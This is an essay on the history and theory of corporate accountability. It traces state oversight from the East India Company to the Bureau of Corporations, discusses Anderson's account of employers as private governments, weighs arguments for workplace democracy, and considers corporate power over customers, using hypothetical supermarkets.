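The India Act of 1784 dealt with the directors' control over what ministers saw. It set up a Board of Control of up to six privy counsellors, including a secretary of state and the chancellor of the exchequer. Board members could see all the Company's papers at any convenient time and demand copies. Keith reproduces the Act, under which the directors also had to send the Board, unasked:

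- minutes and resolutions of directors' and shareholders' meetings, within eight days, where they concerned government or revenue in India;
- every dispatch from India, immediately after it arrived;
- every letter or order on government or revenue that they proposed to send to India, before they sent it.

The last item let the Board control the company's orders as well as read them. The Board had fourteen days to approve a draft or return it with written reasons and instructions, and the directors had to send the amended version. If they failed to produce a draft within fourteen days of a request, the Board could write the orders itself. Shareholders could no longer overturn the directors' decisions once the Board had approved them. The directors resisted, and their disputes with the Board between 1784 and 1791 fill 684 pages of a file that the National Archives list as *Respective powers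 of Court of Directors and Board of Control*.

Parliament largely left the Company's trade alone, so the duty to report depended on what the Company was doing. It had to show ministers the orders it sent to a tax collector in Patna, but not those it sent to a tea buyer in Canton. If the directors thought that an order from the Board had nothing to do with government or revenue, they could ask the king in council to decide whether it did.

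When the Board thought that a matter of war, peace or diplomacy needed secrecy, it sent its orders to a Secret Committee of no more than three directors, who passed them on to India without telling their colleagues. The *East India Company Act 1793* required the Board's secretaries and officers to take an oath of secrecy. *Indian Constitutional Documents* gives the oath that Parliament prescribed for the Secret Committee in 1833, in which each member swore not to reveal the Board's secret orders to anyone except the other members and the clerks who copied them. The Company could thus be fully open with ministers about a coming war while most of its directors and all of its shareholders knew nothing about it.

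### Burke's trust and the people of Bengal

In 1783, Burke spoke in support of a bill to place the East India Company under commissioners named by Parliament. The House of Lords later rejected the bill. The Company's defenders had objected that it would violate the Company's chartered rights. Burke replied with an argument about what kind of right a charter can give, and *In Praise of Edmund Burke's Speech on Fox's East India Bill* (2020) quotes this argument at length.

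He argued that because people are naturally equal, political power over others is artificial, and so is any privilege that excludes them. Such power or privilege can be justified only if its holder ultimately uses it to benefit the people it governs or excludes. Nobody can therefore hold it as an original right or be granted it purely for private benefit. It must be "in the strictest sense a trust", and a trustee has to account for what he does.

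Burke's argument fit the East India Company well, because the Company both ruled people and had a monopoly that kept other English merchants out of the Asian trade. The argument applies to fewer companies today. Under general incorporation, a bakery's charter does not stop anyone else from baking, so a critic who applied Burke's premise to an ordinary business would have to show that the business has power over people.

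A trust normally has a beneficiary who can hold the trustee to account. If an uncle manages a house in trust for his niece, she can demand to see the accounts and take him to court. By Burke's reasoning, the people of Bengal were in the niece's position. But when he asked in the same speech to whom the Company should be accountable, his answer was Parliament, which had given the Company its trust.

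Five years later, Burke went further when he opened the impeachment of Warren Hastings, the former governor-general of Bengal. In the speech that Keith prints, he traced the Company's power to the British Crown and the Mughal emperor. He argued that when the Company accepted the *diwani*, it bound itself to respect the laws and customs of Bengal and to pursue the good of its people, and that this duty survived even though the emperor was now too weak to enforce it. However, Burke was addressing the House of Lords as one of the managers the House of Commons had appointed to prosecute Hastings. The trial lasted seven years, and the Lords acquitted him.

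In Burke's view, then, the Company owed a duty to the people it governed. Those people received almost no information with which to judge whether it had met that duty. The Regulating Act gave them a little. The governor-general's regulations for the Company's settlement at Calcutta took effect only after the Supreme Court there registered them, and the Company first had to publish them and post a copy in the court house for at least twenty days. Anyone in India then had sixty days to appeal to the king in council. Suppose a farmer near Patna, some 300 miles from Calcutta, found that his land tax had gone up. Two directors had to sign a copy for the Treasury of the dispatch that explained the increase, but the farmer had no right to see the dispatch, the accounts that recorded where the money went, or the instructions from London.

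Distance and language would have made it hard to inform him, but the Company's agents had little reason to try. Burke complained in 1783 that very young men governed India without any social contact with its people, and hoped only to make a fortune quickly and go home. Reporting to London did not make up for this. Keith, who thought well of much of the Company's administration, concluded that the uprising of 1857 proved the Company had lost touch with Indian opinion. Parliament transferred the government of India to the Crown the following year.

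The Company's history therefore shows that whom a power is meant to benefit is a separate question from who is entitled to know how it has been used. The charter settled the second question. Ministers received the dispatches because the state had granted the Company its powers, and being ruled by the Company gave nobody in India a similar claim.

### Visitation

The idea that a corporation's founder could inspect it was much older than the Company. English lawyers called this right visitation, and the person who held it was the visitor. A visitor could examine how the corporation was run, hear its members' complaints and correct abuses.

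Who served as visitor depended on the kind of corporation. A bishop normally visited religious bodies. The founder of a college or almshouse, or someone the founder had named, visited it to check that it used the endowment as intended. In 1690, for example, the Bishop of Exeter, as visitor of Exeter College, Oxford, removed its rector, Arthur Bury. The House of Lords later held that the ordinary courts could not reopen the bishop's decision. The king was the visitor of towns and trading companies and, according to the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, acted through the court of King's Bench.

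The king's right of visitation therefore resembled an inspector's much less than the bishop's did. Someone had to bring a case, often by asking the court to make the corporation show its authority for using a particular power. That procedure could end in the loss of the charter, but it did not produce regular reports. Parliament had to legislate to get those from the East India Company.

Rulers could also use the right to inspect against their opponents. When only the state holds that right, its fair use depends on who runs the state. In 1683 Charles II's lawyers persuaded the King's Bench to declare the City of London's charter forfeit. They complained that the City had charged unlawful market tolls and published a petition critical of the king, but Charles also wanted control of a city that had opposed him. Parliament reversed the judgment in 1690.

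### *Hale v. Henkel*

In the United States, legislatures took over the Crown's role as visitor of the corporations they chartered. The Supreme Court relied on this idea in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906). A federal grand jury was investigating whether MacAndrews & Forbes, which made liquorice for flavouring tobacco, had illegally combined with other firms. The jury summoned Edwin Hale, the company's secretary and treasurer, and told him to bring its papers. He refused to answer questions or hand anything over.

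Hale relied partly on the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to give evidence against themselves. The Court held that a corporation has no such protection and that an officer cannot claim it on the corporation's behalf. Justice Henry Brown reasoned that an individual owes the state no account of his private affairs, but a corporation is a "creature of the state" and holds its privileges on condition that it obeys the law and its charter. The legislature therefore keeps the right to investigate its contracts and find out whether it has exceeded its powers. Brown thought it would be strange if a state could grant a company privileges but could not ask how the company had used them.

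Hale had more success with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The Court held that corporations do have this protection. The grand jury had demanded, among other things, all of the company's agreements and correspondence with six other firms, and all the letters it had received from more than a dozen companies since it was founded. The Court thought this demand far too broad because it might have halted the business, and said the government should first show some need for so many papers. Hale still lost because he had also refused to answer questions.

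The two rulings assume different views of what a corporation is. Brown treated it as something the state had made when he denied it the Fifth Amendment's protection. He then allowed it the Fourth Amendment's protection by describing it as an association of individuals who had not given up their rights by acting together, which is close to contract theory. Justice John Marshall Harlan saw the tension and would have denied corporations the Fourth Amendment as well. The compromise is nonetheless workable. The state may ask to see a company's records if it asks for particular ones and has a reason.

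New Jersey had chartered MacAndrews & Forbes, but a federal grand jury wanted its papers. Justice David Brewer objected in dissent that the right of visitation belongs to whoever granted the charter. The majority answered that Congress regulates trade between the states, and that the federal government may enforce its own laws against a company as if it had created the company. That rule may be sensible, but it no longer follows from the idea that whoever creates a company may inspect it.

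### Roosevelt and the Bureau of Corporations

President Theodore Roosevelt wanted the federal government to look into large companies before anyone had accused them of a crime. In the 1890s and early 1900s, firms in oil, tobacco, steel and other industries had merged into huge combinations, which Americans called trusts (not in Burke's sense). In his first annual message to Congress, in December 1901, Roosevelt called publicity the only sure remedy then available.

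Roosevelt had two reasons for wanting the government to inspect large corporations. The first was concession theory in brief: large corporations exist only because a country's institutions create and protect them, so the government may check that they work in harmony with those institutions. The second was that nobody outside the companies knew enough about their prices, costs and agreements to choose sensibly among proposals to break up, tax or license the trusts. Roosevelt thought the government should get the facts first and decide on further remedies afterwards. This second argument would apply just as well to a large partnership.

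Congress created the Bureau of Corporations in February 1903. Its commissioner could investigate almost any company that traded across state lines, except railways, which already had a regulator. He could compel witnesses to testify and produce documents. He reported to the president, who decided how much to publish. Roosevelt saw publicity as the remedy for corporate abuses, but the law gave the public no right to the Bureau's findings.

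The Bureau's early investigation of the beef industry went badly. Many readers thought its 1905 report was too kind to the big meatpackers. The government prosecuted the packers anyway, but in 1906 a judge in Chicago dismissed the charges against the individual defendants because they had gained immunity by giving the Bureau information. Congress narrowed the immunity rule later that year.

The Bureau had more success with oil. In May 1906 it reported that railways had been giving Standard Oil secret low rates worth at least $750,000 a year. Secret rates were already illegal, so prosecutors could act on the findings. In November the government sued to break up Standard Oil, based partly on the Bureau's work, and the Supreme Court ordered the breakup in 1911. The Bureau also published long studies of tobacco, steel and other industries. It could not order a company to change its behaviour,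 and its reports had the most effect when they revealed something that a court or Congress could deal with.

In 1915 the Federal Trade Commission absorbed the Bureau of Corporations. The Commission could require companies to file reports and could publish what it learned when it thought this was in the public interest, but Congress barred it from publishing trade secrets or the names of customers. As with the East India Company, officials could see more than the public could, but the law now specified some of what had to stay secret.

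### After general incorporation

By the time of *Hale v. Henkel*, most American companies had obtained their charters by filling in forms. Claassen explains that under general incorporation, governments stopped assessing whether a proposed corporation would serve a public interest. This does not mean they gave up the right to inspect a company once it was running.

British law shows most clearly that the state kept a form of visitation even after incorporation became routine. Under the Companies Act 1862, seven people could form a company by signing and registering a document. The same Act let the Board of Trade, a government department, appoint inspectors to examine a company's affairs, though usually only if holders of a fifth of its shares (a third for banks) asked for it. In America, MacAndrews & Forbes had a routine charter from New Jersey, and the Supreme Court still held that the government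 could investigate it.

General incorporation did take away much of what an inspector would look for. Brown described the reserved right as a way to learn whether a company had exceeded its powers. An official could compare a bridge company's conduct with its charter to build a bridge. But if a charter allows any lawful business, the company can hardly exceed it without breaking some other law, and the official might as well investigate under that law. The Bureau of Corporations did roughly this when it looked for monopoly and secret railway rates and paid little attention to whether Standard Oil had kept to its charter.

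Judges continued to cite the charter. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), salt producers objected when the Federal Trade Commission ordered them to report on how they were complying with a ruling against price-fixing. The Supreme Court upheld the order. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that corporations cannot claim the same privacy as individuals, partly because they enjoy the privilege of acting as artificial persons. He also set limits that have little to do with charters: the agency must have authority to make the inquiry, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant.

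Other decisions suggest that the charter was never essential. In 1944 the Court held that a trade union official could not use the Fifth Amendment to withhold the union's records, although the union was not a corporation. In *Bellis v. United States* (1974) it applied the same rule to a three-partner law firm. The Court relied on the fact that the records belonged to an organised group and the person holding them did so on the group's behalf. General incorporation left the state's right to inspect corporations in place, but the right has since spread to bodies the state never chartered. If a grand jury asked for the accounts of the two supermarket groups, Moor's partners would have to hand over their firm's books just as Dale's directors would.

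## Employers as private governments

The East India Company ruled millions of people in Bengal, but being ruled by it gave none of them a right to see its accounts. In *Liberty, Equality, and Private Government*, Anderson (2015) argues that people who have to take orders do have a claim on whoever gives the orders, regardless of how that party got its power. Her main example is the employer.

*Private Government* is based on two Tanner Lectures that Elizabeth Anderson gave at Princeton. The second opens by describing an ordinary American workplace as if it were a country, without at first saying so. Almost everyone in this country has a superior to obey. Nobody elects the superiors, who can change their orders without notice and read other people's email. The government, with the chief executive as dictator, owns all the factories and plans production from the top. It cannot imprison anyone,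 so its usual punishment is exile, which means losing your job. Anderson obviously wants to shock her audience, but her argument rests on the definition that follows.

### Two conditions and four kinds of privacy

According to Anderson, you live under a private government if:

- someone can give you orders in some area of your life and punish you for disobeying, and
- over a wide range of cases, they treat what they order and why they punish you as none of your business.

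Suppose Nadia is a cashier at Moor, the supermarket partnership. One Monday her manager moves her to the night shift without giving a reason, and she knows he will cut her hours if she refuses. Moor meets both conditions. A shopper may not get an explanation for a rise in the price of milk either, but he does not live under Moor's government, because Moor can't order him to do anything. A taxpayer has to obey the tax office, but its authority over him is mostly public because it publishes its rules, he can appeal against a fine, and he can vote for a party that would change the law.

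When Anderson says that something is none of your business, she means at least one of four things: you are not entitled to know about it, the people who decide it do not have to consider your interests, you have no say in the decision, or you cannot hold those people to account. Moor can treat Nadia in all four ways. It can refuse to tell her why she is on nights, ignore that she has a small child, write the rota rules without asking the staff, and leave her with nobody to complain to who could overrule the manager.

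If Moor posted its full reasons on the staff noticeboard and changed nothing else, Nadia would know why she was working nights but would still have no say in the decision. So disclosure alone can't turn a private government into a public one. Without disclosure, though, she would find it hard to argue for her interests, vote sensibly on a new rota or show that her manager had broken the rules.

Privacy in this sense is always privacy from somebody. Moor's accounts are every partner's business but, in Moor's view, not Nadia's. Anderson also notes that usually many more people are entitled to know about something than to have a say in it. For example, anyone can read a town's budget, but only residents vote for the council.

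Anderson is mainly concerned with what philosophers call republican freedom, which a kind manager would not give Nadia. People have negative freedom when nobody interferes with them, and positive freedom when they have plenty of good options. They have republican freedom only when nobody has arbitrary, unaccountable power over them. A king's favourite may be rich and do as he likes, but he lacks republican freedom because the king can throw him into a dungeon on a whim. Nadia is in much less danger, but if her hours depend on her manager's mood, she lacks republican freedom even in the months when his mood is good.

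### Employment law instead of a charter

Neither condition requires a charter. Anderson remarks in a note that in a partnership, unlike a corporation, an oligarchy governs the firm and owns its assets. This difference matters little to Nadia, who would take the same orders at Dale, the incorporated supermarket group. Unlike concession theory, Anderson's theory treats both groups alike, because both can give people orders and punish them.

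In *Private Government*, a review of the book based on the lectures, Blanc (2018) points out that Anderson deals mainly with large corporations, but that her argument seems to apply to small businesses too, and perhaps to churches.

The state still has a role in the theory, through employment law. Employment in the United States is at will by default, so an employer may dismiss someone for any reason or none, with exceptions such as racial discrimination. Few workers negotiate this rule; they accept it along with the job. It allows employers to dismiss people for what they do at home. Anderson recalls that the Ford Motor Company once inspected workers' houses unannounced and paid its five-dollar daily wage only to those who kept them clean and did not drink. In 2013 Penn State University threatened to charge employees $100 a month if they would not answer a health survey that asked about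 their marriages and sex lives. It suspended the charge after an uproar.

Economists have a good explanation for why firms have managers. Between the Civil War and the First World War, some New England factories let independent contractors work the machines and sell the parts they made to one another. The contractors hoarded information, wore out the machinery and kept renegotiating prices. A manager who can tell people what to do avoids these problems. Anderson accepts this explanation but argues that it covers only part of an employer's power. It justifies letting Moor tell Nadia which till to use, but not letting Moor dismiss her for a Facebook post about an election. This part of her case fits the United States better than most other rich countries, where employers normally need a reason to dismiss someone.

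### Exit, rules, rights and voice

Anderson considers how well four ways of protecting people from a government would work against an employer. One is exit, because employers have to compete for workers who can leave. She wants the law to presume against noncompete clauses, which bar people from working for a rival for some time after they leave. These clauses had spread from engineers to hairdressers and sandwich makers. California refuses to enforce them, and its economy has not suffered.

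Another protection is the rule of law, under which authorities publish their rules in advance, apply them equally and give people a hearing before punishing them. Only some of this can apply in a workplace. Traffic law lets drivers choose their destinations, but Walmart has to tell its lorry drivers what to collect, when to deliver it and which road to take. Managers also need to reassign staff when someone falls ill, and firms will hire fewer people if dismissing them is very expensive. But many large firms already have staff handbooks and investigate complaints of sexual harassment through set procedures, so they could presumably do the same for other complaints.

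A workers' bill of rights would bar employers from regulating some matters at all. Anderson would include off-duty politics, speech and sexual choices. The list would also protect some rights that most people assume they already have, such as using the toilet at work. Nabisco, a biscuit maker, once threatened women on its production line with three-day suspensions for doing so, and American regulators did not establish a right to use a toilet until 1998. But such rights set a minimum for every workplace, and the worst-paid workers often cannot enforce them.

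For these reasons Anderson concludes that nothing can adequately replace giving workers a voice in governing the firm. She is unsure what form that voice should take. In firms that workers own and run, people with different skills and interests may find it hard to agree. American unions often give workers their only effective voice, but she thinks unions cause some inefficiency and take an adversarial stance that many workers dislike. She speaks well of codetermination, the German system in which workers elect some members of a company's supervisory board.

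Her commitment to workplace democracy is therefore limited. She holds that employers must be accountable to workers and that workers need some voice, but she does not say that workers must elect their managers, own the firm or hold a majority on its board. She states that she is not defending any particular model. Blanc reports that, in her later reply to critics, she explained that she limits her demand for democracy only because firms still need some coordination.

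Some of her allies think she should have been bolder. In *Envisioning Worker Voice in the Private Government(s) of the Twenty-First Century*, Jaret, writing as a union lawyer, finds it odd to worry about the monopoly power of unions when they represent about 7% of American private-sector workers. Jaret adds that "nonadversarial" schemes can lull employees into thinking they have protection they lack. She also doubts that workers can always tell who governs them. A cleaner at Dale who works for a subcontractor may gain little from having a voice there if Dale can replace the subcontractor at a month's notice.

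### The firm as a small state

Other theorists argue that firms should be democracies because they resemble states. *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985), by the political scientist Robert Dahl, contains the best-known version of this argument. Dahl reasoned that when an association makes decisions that bind its members, each member's interests deserve equal consideration, and that adults are normally the best judges of their own interests. He concluded that the members have a right to govern the association democratically. If this argument justifies democracy in a state, it also justifies democracy in a firm, where decisions bind the workers. Anyone who rejects it for firms has to explain why it still works for states. Dahl favoured firms that their workers own together and govern with one vote each, which goes well beyond what Anderson asks for.

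*Firms, States, and Democracy* (González-Ricoy 2014) calls this the parallel-case argument and applies it to two common objections. The first is that workers lack the expertise to run a company. But few voters could run a treasury, so democracies let them elect people who can appoint experts. The second is that only those who supply the capital should have a say. Landowners once argued in a similar way that only they should vote, and few people now find that convincing.

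Landemore and Ferreras (2016), in *In Defense of Workplace Democracy*, defend the comparison against a longer list of objections, including that workers consent to their jobs and that firms have different ends from states. Ferreras (2023), in *Democratizing the Corporation*, sets out what a democratic firm could look like. She distinguishes the corporation, which organises the shareholders' capital, from the firm, which also includes the people who work there, whom she calls "labor investors". A firm also affects customers and neighbours, but in her view its rules govern only the workers, so they should share in its government while the state protects everyone else.

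Ferreras proposes that a firm have a parliament with two chambers, one elected by shareholders and one by workers. The chief executive and other top managers need a majority in both chambers to take office. They then present a plan for strategy, wages, jobs and the return to shareholders, which also needs both majorities. Ferreras compares this to British history, where the House of Lords had to accept the House of Commons alongside it. She hopes many firms will eventually go further and let their workers buy out the shareholders.

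Suppose Dale's managers want to close twelve shops. Under the German system for large companies, the supervisory board might have ten members for the shareholders and ten for the workers. If the vote is tied, the chair, whom the shareholders' side chooses, casts the deciding vote, so the plan can pass without support from any worker representative. Under Ferreras's system, the plan fails unless a majority of the workers' chamber supports it. The subcontracted cleaner could vote for members of that chamber if she earned most of her living from Dale, which partly addresses Jaret's worry.

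The obvious danger is deadlock. Ferreras replies that members of the US Congress get paid even when Congress is stuck, while shareholders and workers both lose money if their firm stops operating. That reply is reassuring about a strike or a bankruptcy, but less so about a slow decline in which each side would rather wait than give way. *Workplace Democracy, the Bicameral Firm, and Stakeholder Theory*, a comment on the proposal, raises the same risk and adds that once managers no longer put shareholders first, it is unclear what counts as good management. Dale's managers could justify either keeping the twelve shops or closing them, depending on which chamber they wanted to please.

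### Whether workers can simply leave

Many critics think the comparison between firms and states fails because nobody has to work for a particular firm. The philosopher Richard Arneson considers this the most significant difference, according to *Little Republics* (González-Ricoy, 2021). The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz went further in 1972 and denied that employers have any authority at all. In their view, telling a typist to type a letter is like telling a grocer to sell you tuna, because either side can end the arrangement at any time.

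Anderson answers the objection that workers can quit by pointing out that Mussolini was still a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. Although either side can end the employment, the consequences are also unequal. If an employee quits, her manager keeps his job, but if he dismisses her, she loses hers.

Tyler Cowen, an economist who replied to Anderson in the book, thinks competition for workers gives employers good reason to treat them well. Cetty summarises his argument in *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on 'Private Government'*, a paper for the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank. If Dale raised wages to hire ten more cashiers, it might have to pay its existing cashiers the higher wage too. Offering better shifts or a more relaxed dress code would be cheaper. Large firms also have reputations to protect. Cowen grants that many workers find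 it expensive to leave, but he blames government policies such as tying health insurance to jobs. He adds that an employer who dismisses someone for racist posts may be protecting the other staff.

The best answer to the exit argument draws on Dahl's comparison of firms to towns. Moving to the next town is often about as easy as changing jobs, but nobody concludes that this makes mayoral elections unnecessary. González-Ricoy explains that people who stay in a town remain under its authority every day, and its decisions affect their basic interests. The same is true of people who stay in a job. He also imagines two equally ruthless dictators, only one of whom lets people leave. That dictator is somewhat less bad, but his power still needs checks.

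These examples show that a right to leave does not make unchecked power acceptable, though the right may still matter. The philosopher Jessica Flanigan would make leaving a job easier by paying everyone a basic income. She and the political theorist Jacob Levy compare jobs to other unequal relationships that people freely enter. Levy calls churches and marriages "islands of unfreedom" in a free society. Cetty replies that most people can live without joining a church but not without an income. That is right for now, although a generous basic income would weaken the reply.

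### What is wrong with having a boss

The philosopher Niko Kolodny, another contributor to the book, asks what exactly is wrong with being subject to a boss's will, leaving aside abuse. This question would remain even if job markets were better. As Blanc reports, Kolodny notes that a woman who sews at home for piece rates, or whose clients monitor her work, may have a harder life than many employees even though she has no boss. He also wonders why, if subjection itself is the problem, Anderson does not demand that workers have all the rights of citizens.

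Anderson replied that it is objectionable to be an inferior at work, because inferiors lack autonomy, their interests count for less and others look down on them. This helps explain why a considerate manager is not enough, but it combines two complaints that call for different remedies. The first is that a manager can act on a whim. Written rules and an independent appeal would remove most of that problem without workers needing to vote. The second is that one adult ranks below another, which appeals would not change, so it gives a stronger case for letting workers choose their managers. Anderson's remedies fit the first complaint better. Blanc observes that her reply leaves open how much democracy a firm should give up for coordination.

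### Force, final authority and limited purposes

Critics also argue that a state can send armed police to someone who disobeys, while a firm can at worst dismiss him. González-Ricoy agrees that force calls for stricter controls, but he argues that authority can need controls even where there is no force. A government that issues a public apology or decides how to use its own land does not coerce anybody, yet citizens still expect it to answer to them. Losing a job can also lead to poverty and depression, so the threat of dismissal can control people's behaviour quite effectively.

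Firms also lack the final say, since a worker can take an employer to court and voters can change the laws under which employers operate. González-Ricoy argues that this control through the state does not give workers democratic control over their employers, and again compares the firm to a town. National elections do not make local ones pointless, because a mayor has a good deal of discretion within national law. A power can also have a democratic origin and still be unacceptable in use, as when a majority of voters creates a president for life whom nobody can remove.

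The firm's limited purpose makes a bigger difference. A supermarket exists to sell groceries, and it can forbid cashiers to wear a crucifix at the till but cannot forbid them to be Christian. But a liberal state lets citizens pursue their own aims, while an employer sets its workers' aims for eight hours a day. Its authority within those hours is also open-ended, because no contract can cover every broken freezer and absent colleague.

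González-Ricoy concludes that there is a "pro tanto" requirement, one that holds unless something weightier overrides it, to put checks on employers like those on legitimate states. He accepts that efficiency matters, and he does not want contracts to spell out every task. This is a reasonable conclusion to draw from the comparison. It supports accountability to workers but does not settle whether they should have a works council, a third of board seats or a veto. Dahl's conclusion requires firms to resemble states more closely, enough that the same kind of democracy suits both.

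### What labour market evidence could settle

Part of this dispute is about facts. Cetty sets out what Anderson's critics would have to show, and gathers evidence that mostly favours Anderson. The paper belongs to a project that aims to re-establish the idea that workers and employers have unequal bargaining power, and Anderson wrote its preface. It is therefore not a neutral review, but Cetty asks the right questions.

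Cowen's argument holds only if workers can leave for a comparable job without much loss. Economists use the word monopsony for an employer's power over wages when workers have few alternatives, and Cowen argues that even Walmart lacks this power in most places. Cetty replies that a firm does not have to be the only employer in town to have some power over its workers, because searching for a new job takes time and money. A review of the research found strong evidence that such power lowers wages substantially.

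Noncompete clauses make leaving even harder. In a survey of 11,505 people, 18.1% were working under one. More than 30% of people with such a clause first heard about it after they had accepted the job, and about a quarter of those said they would have reconsidered if they had known. A threat to quit is also weak when jobs are scarce. Between 1979 and 2019, the American unemployment rate averaged 6.2% overall and 11.9% for Black workers.

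Cowen's argument also requires firms to offer higher wages where conditions are worse. Cetty cites research that often finds worse jobs pay less. This counts against Cowen but does not refute him, since highly skilled people can get both good pay and good treatment. A better test would follow similar workers as their options change. If Cowen is right, employers should search fewer bags and take less interest in what staff post online when a state stops enforcing noncompete clauses or unemployment falls. If employers' behaviour hardly changed, Anderson would have good evidence that exit is a weak protection.

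Surveys of job satisfaction do little to settle the dispute over employers' power. In 2019 the polling company Gallup classed 40% of American workers as having good jobs, 44% as having mediocre ones and 16% as having bad ones. But workers were most disappointed with their pay and benefits, and someone who is unhappy with her wages may have no objection to how she is managed. It would be more useful to know how often employers punish people for their private lives. Cowen says that such abuses are relatively few, and Anderson responded with more examples.

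The evidence on the cost of reform is also mixed. Cowen cites a study which found that codetermination reduced the value of German companies' shares by about 26%, which he attributes to lower productivity. Anderson responded that shareholders might lose because workers receive more of what the firm produces. A later study by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, which Cetty quotes, found that German firms with worker representatives on their boards had more capital, contrary to the fear that investors would hold back. However, workers had a third of the seats in those firms, so the study provides little evidence of how investors would react to a veto like the one Ferreras proposes.

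If evidence showed that most workers could easily leave their jobs, private government would be a much less urgent problem, but Anderson would still object to it in principle. She compares private government to the old law of marriage, under which a wife could not own property and her husband controlled her movements. Easy divorce would have helped some women, but it would not have justified giving husbands that power.

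### What workers are entitled to know

Anderson's critics sometimes propose disclosure as an alternative to her remedies. The economist Michael Munger suggests that employers should state the limits of their authority before anyone takes a job, so that workers can refuse and any later addition counts as fraud. Disclosure would have helped the people who learned about their noncompete clauses too late. But Cetty points out that an employer can state wages and hours in advance more easily than the pace and intensity of the work. Employers can also change the terms later. The software company Epic Systems emailed its employees a new agreement that required them to take wage claims to private arbitration, and treated anyone who kept coming to work as having accepted it.

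A disclosure duty based on Anderson's theory would therefore have to last as long as the employment does. Her second condition indicates what the duty should cover, since a government is private partly because it treats its orders and its reasons for punishing people as none of their business. Nadia should be able to read the rules before they apply to her. They should state what she must do, how Moor monitors her, what it may punish and whether any of this extends to her time off. A manager could not give much notice of urgent instructions, but Moor could set out in advance the limits on what he may demand.

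If Moor punishes her, it owes her the reason and the evidence early enough for her to respond to someone who can change the decision. González-Ricoy would apply public rules, advance notice and due process to decisions about pay, promotion and shifts as well as dismissal. Moor could show her the whole of her disciplinary file and publish figures that let the staff see whether managers treat people consistently. Her colleagues need not all read the file itself, since it is only partly their business.

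Pay is a harder case because each person's salary is also information about that person. Cetty draws on the legal scholar Cynthia Estlund, who argues that requiring employers to disclose meaningful pay information would probably reduce discrimination and favouritism. Estlund considers the objections that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, harm morale and override the wishes of employees who prefer secrecy, but finds them insufficient. Publishing pay bands for each job would answer most of Nadia's questions without naming anyone.

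How much workers should be told about a company's plans depends on how much say they should have in them. Under European Union law, large companies operating in several member states can have European Works Councils. According to Ferreras, there are more than a thousand of these councils, and managers meet them at least once a year to explain the company's economic situation. The councils can advise on a plan but cannot veto it. If Dale's workers had only this advisory role, they would need to hear about the twelve closures early enough to suggest alternatives. If they had their own chamber, their representatives would need the same forecasts and costings as the shareholders' representatives before either side voted.

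Dale could keep some plans secret for a while. If it is negotiating to buy a rival, it could tell a few elected representatives in confidence and inform everyone else once the talks end. Anderson's definition allows this because it concerns employers who withhold information from workers in a wide range of cases. But Dale would need a better reason for each secret than avoiding embarrassment.

Under this theory, Dale owes these duties to the people it governs. Its cashiers could ask to see the case for closing their shop before the board decides. The customers who will have to drive forty minutes for vegetables could not make the same demand, because Dale has never been able to give them orders.

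## Company power over customers and the wider public

If Dale runs the only supermarket in a town, its customers there depend on the company even though they do not take orders from it. Some theorists think this kind of dependence lets a company govern people who neither work for it nor own any part of it.

### Property as power over people

Cohen (1927) argued in *Property and Sovereignty* that "dominion over things is also imperium over our fellow human beings", imperium being the Latin word for the power to command. Lawyers usually treat property as rule over things and sovereignty as rule over people, a separation that he argued hides this power. The owner of a field has the right to keep everyone else off it. If other people need the field to live, the owner can make them work for him in return for using it.

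Property law also affects who will receive wealth that nobody has produced yet. When a court rules that a gas company may earn 6% on its investment, the company gains a claim on what its customers will earn in the future. Cohen compared this to a power to tax. He thought producers also shaped how people lived, since in 1927 it was already hard to wear clothes very different from what manufacturers chose to make.

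Cohen did not mean this as an argument against private property. Every society needs some form of government, and he accepted that property gives people security and a reason to work. But he thought people should judge property law as they judge any government, and that large owners could have positive duties to the public. For example, the owner of a city tenement already had to light the halls and provide fire escapes, and Cohen said such an owner was in fact a public official.

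The philosopher Arthur Ripstein, in a later article also titled *Property and Sovereignty*, accepts that owners and sovereigns both tell other people what to do, but warns against treating either as a version of the other. Unlike a minister, who may use his office only for the public's purposes, an owner may normally use her field for her own. Merrill, in *Property and Sovereignty, Information and Audience*, agrees with Cohen that property is a form of government, but thinks its relation to state power depends on whether the owner is dealing with strangers, trading partners, neighbours or people who share the property. Neither reply refutes Cohen's main observation, but they suggest that he moved too quickly from the fact that owners have power to the conclusion that they resemble officials.

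### Berle's chain store

In *The Large Corporation as an Institution and Some Legal Results*, the lawyer Adolf Berle (1954) made a similar claim about large corporations. He told an audience of company lawyers that about 135 corporations controlled 45% of American manufacturing output. He called these corporations, which the state relied on for steel, oil and other necessities, "quasi-political". He pointed out that if the major oil companies refused to sell petrol to Black customers, those customers could not use cars, even though no legislature had banned them from driving.

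Two years earlier, Berle (1952), in *Constitutional Limitations on Corporate Activity*, had proposed a test that judges could apply. The American Constitution limits what governments may do to individuals, but it mostly does not restrict private parties. Berle wanted the same limits to apply to any corporation that the state had chartered and that had enough economic power to seriously damage someone's constitutional rights.

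He imagined a summer resort where one chain owns all the shops and joins a local scheme to keep outsiders away by refusing to serve them. One shop's refusal would hardly matter to a family if there were fifty independent shops, but the chain's refusal might force them to leave. Berle reasoned the same way about housing. One landlord's dislike of his tenants' religion might be a private matter, but the same prejudice in someone who owned 90% of the available homes would be a public one.

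The condition about the charter has the same weakness as concession theory. A family that cannot buy food is no better off if the chain is a partnership like Moor. Berle's second condition is therefore more important, but he was cautious about that one too. He expected judges to protect customers long before they protected car dealers and petrol station operators from the manufacturers who supplied them, because protecting dealers would require judges to review ordinary business decisions about who was a good dealer.

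### Affecting people and governing them

Ciepley objects that affecting the public is too broad and vague a test of whether a company governs, because every powerful actor does it. When a singer cancels a tour, hotels in ten cities lose bookings, and an investor who sells a currency can raise the price of food for millions of people. By this test, the singer and the investor would be governments. The test also gives no way to decide how large an effect must be to count.

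The objection succeeds against Cohen's clothing manufacturers, who limited what people could buy but did not forbid anyone to sew a coat at home. It also succeeds against the claim that Dale governs a town when it closes the shop there. The residents lose something important, and their council may have good reason to subsidise a replacement, but Dale has not told them to do anything.

Now suppose the shop stays open, and Dale's cameras match the face of a customer named Omar to a photograph of a shoplifter. The manager bans him from every Dale shop for a year. Omar says they have the wrong man, but nobody at Dale will review the evidence, and the nearest other supermarket is forty minutes away. Dale has made a rule, decided that Omar broke it and punished him, which is much closer to what governments do than closing a shop is.

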